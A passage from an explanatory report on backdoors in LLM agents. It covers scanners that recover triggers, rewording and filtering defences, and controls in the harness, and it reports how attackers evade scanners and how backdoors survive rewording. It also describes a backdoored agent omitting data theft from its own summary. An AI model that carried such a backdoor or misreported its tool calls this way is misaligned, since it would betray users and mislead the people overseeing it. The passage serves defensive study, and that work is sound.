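A scanner often doesn't need to find the whole trigger, because some of the backdoored models responded to fragments of it. For one very small model, a single token worked about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact matches.

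None of these models was tested as an agent. The last step of the scan measures either how similar the answers are or how many security flaws the code contains, so scanning an agent would require a new version that examines tool calls. The test questions would also have to come with suitable tools, because a backdoor could fire only when the harness offers a particular tool.

The scanner is best suited to fixed phrases, which an attacker would type or trick a victim into pasting. Triggers that are topics ordinary users bring up are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's premise and failed to find the Harry Potter trigger, but it used a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might do better. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, starting from a known harmful action. Their methods worked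 on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Some checks don't require the model to repeat its training data. Khilar recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small text models. But an attacker who adapted the training to evade this method reduced recovery to 0 of 16 without weakening the backdoor.

*SilentCall* tests whether running a model at a very high temperature, which makes its choices more random, can expose the payload without the trigger. The backdoored models produced the malicious call on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while clean models never did. The researchers recognised the call because they had planted it, but a company would need some other way to tell that a call was malicious, such as the monitor described above.

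Liu and Yan's backdoors fired only after quantization, so a company should run all such checks on the compressed model it will deploy.

### Does rewording the request help?

Rewriting the request before the agent sees it might remove a trigger phrase. But the rewritten request must keep the original meaning, so rewriting can't remove a trigger that is part of that meaning. For example, a request for sneakers must still mention sneakers or something similar.

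The ReAgent researchers tested this defence on the same three triggers. After rewording, the attack still succeeded in 84% to 98% of shopping tests and 97% to 99% of database tests. On the operating-system task, where the trigger was ".txt", the rates were 46% to 58% when the agent's thoughts mentioned the payload and 80% to 90% when they didn't. Rewording may have removed the file extension from some requests, but the comparison doesn't include success rates without a defence, so it is hard to say how much rewording helped.

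In these tests, the backdoored agent did the rewording itself. A clean model would be safer, because it would have no hidden rule to follow when it read the trigger.

A phrase that adds nothing to the request should be easier to remove. Liu and Yan came closest to testing this, but they measured how well their backdoors survived rewording, not how well rewording worked as a defence. When they changed the phrase's capitalisation, punctuation or position, or paraphrased it lightly, the backdoors' success rates stayed within about 15 percentage points of the original. Only rewriting the whole sentence containing the phrase weakened the backdoors. So a defender would have to rewrite requests thoroughly, at the risk of changing a file name or an amount of money.

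Filters that delete odd words caught rare triggers such as "cf" in the classifiers described earlier, but they work less well on agent triggers. In the ReAgent study, the filter ONION ranked these triggers only about twentieth most suspicious on average, because ".txt" and "update" look normal in a request about files or databases. Wang and colleagues also propose checking inputs for anomalies but didn't test this, and a customer's question about sneakers would contain little for such a check to flag.

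### Matching the defence to the supplier

Defences that act outside the model can work without finding the backdoor, but some depend on who enters the trigger.

| Measure | Attacker types the trigger | Ordinary user writes it | Tricked victim enters it | Evidence on agent backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and permissions tied to the requester | Limits the attacker to their own rights | Little help | Little help | Untested |
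| Rewording the request | May remove a fixed phrase | Can't remove a topic | May remove a fixed phrase | Tested, mostly on words that carry meaning, with poor results |
| Monitoring tool calls | Helps | Helps | Helps | Tested on one payload with a date trigger |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Helps against theft of data | Helps against theft of data | Helps against theft of data | Proposed |
| Separating memory access from network access | Helps against theft of data | Helps against theft of data | Helps against theft of data | Proposed |
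| Confirmation of serious actions | Helps if someone else confirms | Helps | Helps if the victim reads the details | Untested |

An attacker who types the trigger usually wants to use the agent's permissions, as in the confused deputy problem. If the harness gives each tool call only the permissions of the person who made the request, a customer who can't issue refunds can't make the agent issue one, with or without a backdoor. Identity checks also make the attacker easier to trace, but they don't keep out a registered customer or a dishonest employee.

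These measures do little to protect a streamer whose question about OBS and Twitch triggers the backdoor, or a victim who pastes in a prompt from a website. Both are genuine users who are permitted to read their own stored details, so the harness would correctly confirm their permission and then run the payload.

Zhang and Pei recommend controls that apply no matter who made the request. The harness could let search tools contact only approved servers and limit how much data those tools send. It could inspect outgoing calls for long, unreadable strings or for text copied from the user's memory. It could also forbid an agent that has read private memory from contacting arbitrary servers in the same task without special permission.

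Zhang and Pei propose these controls because the ones they tested had failed. They tested rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, and two commonly used filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. All of them examine the text a search returns, but the stolen data is in the outgoing request. When the attacker's server replied with only relevant information, at least 98.8% of its replies got through. Zhang and Pei left tests of their own proposals to future work.

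Separating memory from the network would block the attack even if nobody discovered the trigger. The streamer's assistant could read the stored email address or contact an unfamiliar server, but not both. This would also block some legitimate tasks that need both, such as booking a hotel with the user's saved address. Limiting only web requests would leave other ways to send data out, such as the DNS lookups in Haryati and Zychlinski's backdoor.

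Defenders can require a person to approve serious actions, but whether this stops an attack depends on who that person is. An attacker who types the trigger to get a refund will also approve the refund, so the company has to ask one of its own employees. An innocent user is a better judge. A streamer, for example, has good reason to refuse a request to send personal details to an unknown server. But an attacker who tricks a user into typing the trigger may also tell them to click "approve".

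The harness should ask the user for confirmation and show the actual tool call, because a backdoored agent can leave the theft out of its own summary. *SilentCall* also predicts that users will stop reviewing calls once a model has a record of good work. Asking only about serious actions, such as deleting files or sending private data, would give users fewer requests to read.

None of these outside controls does much against the sneaker backdoor. The agent sends no private data, uses its tools as the customer asked, and buys a product the customer may approve. A shop could look for this kind of bias by giving the same requests to an unrelated model and comparing how often each chooses Adidas.
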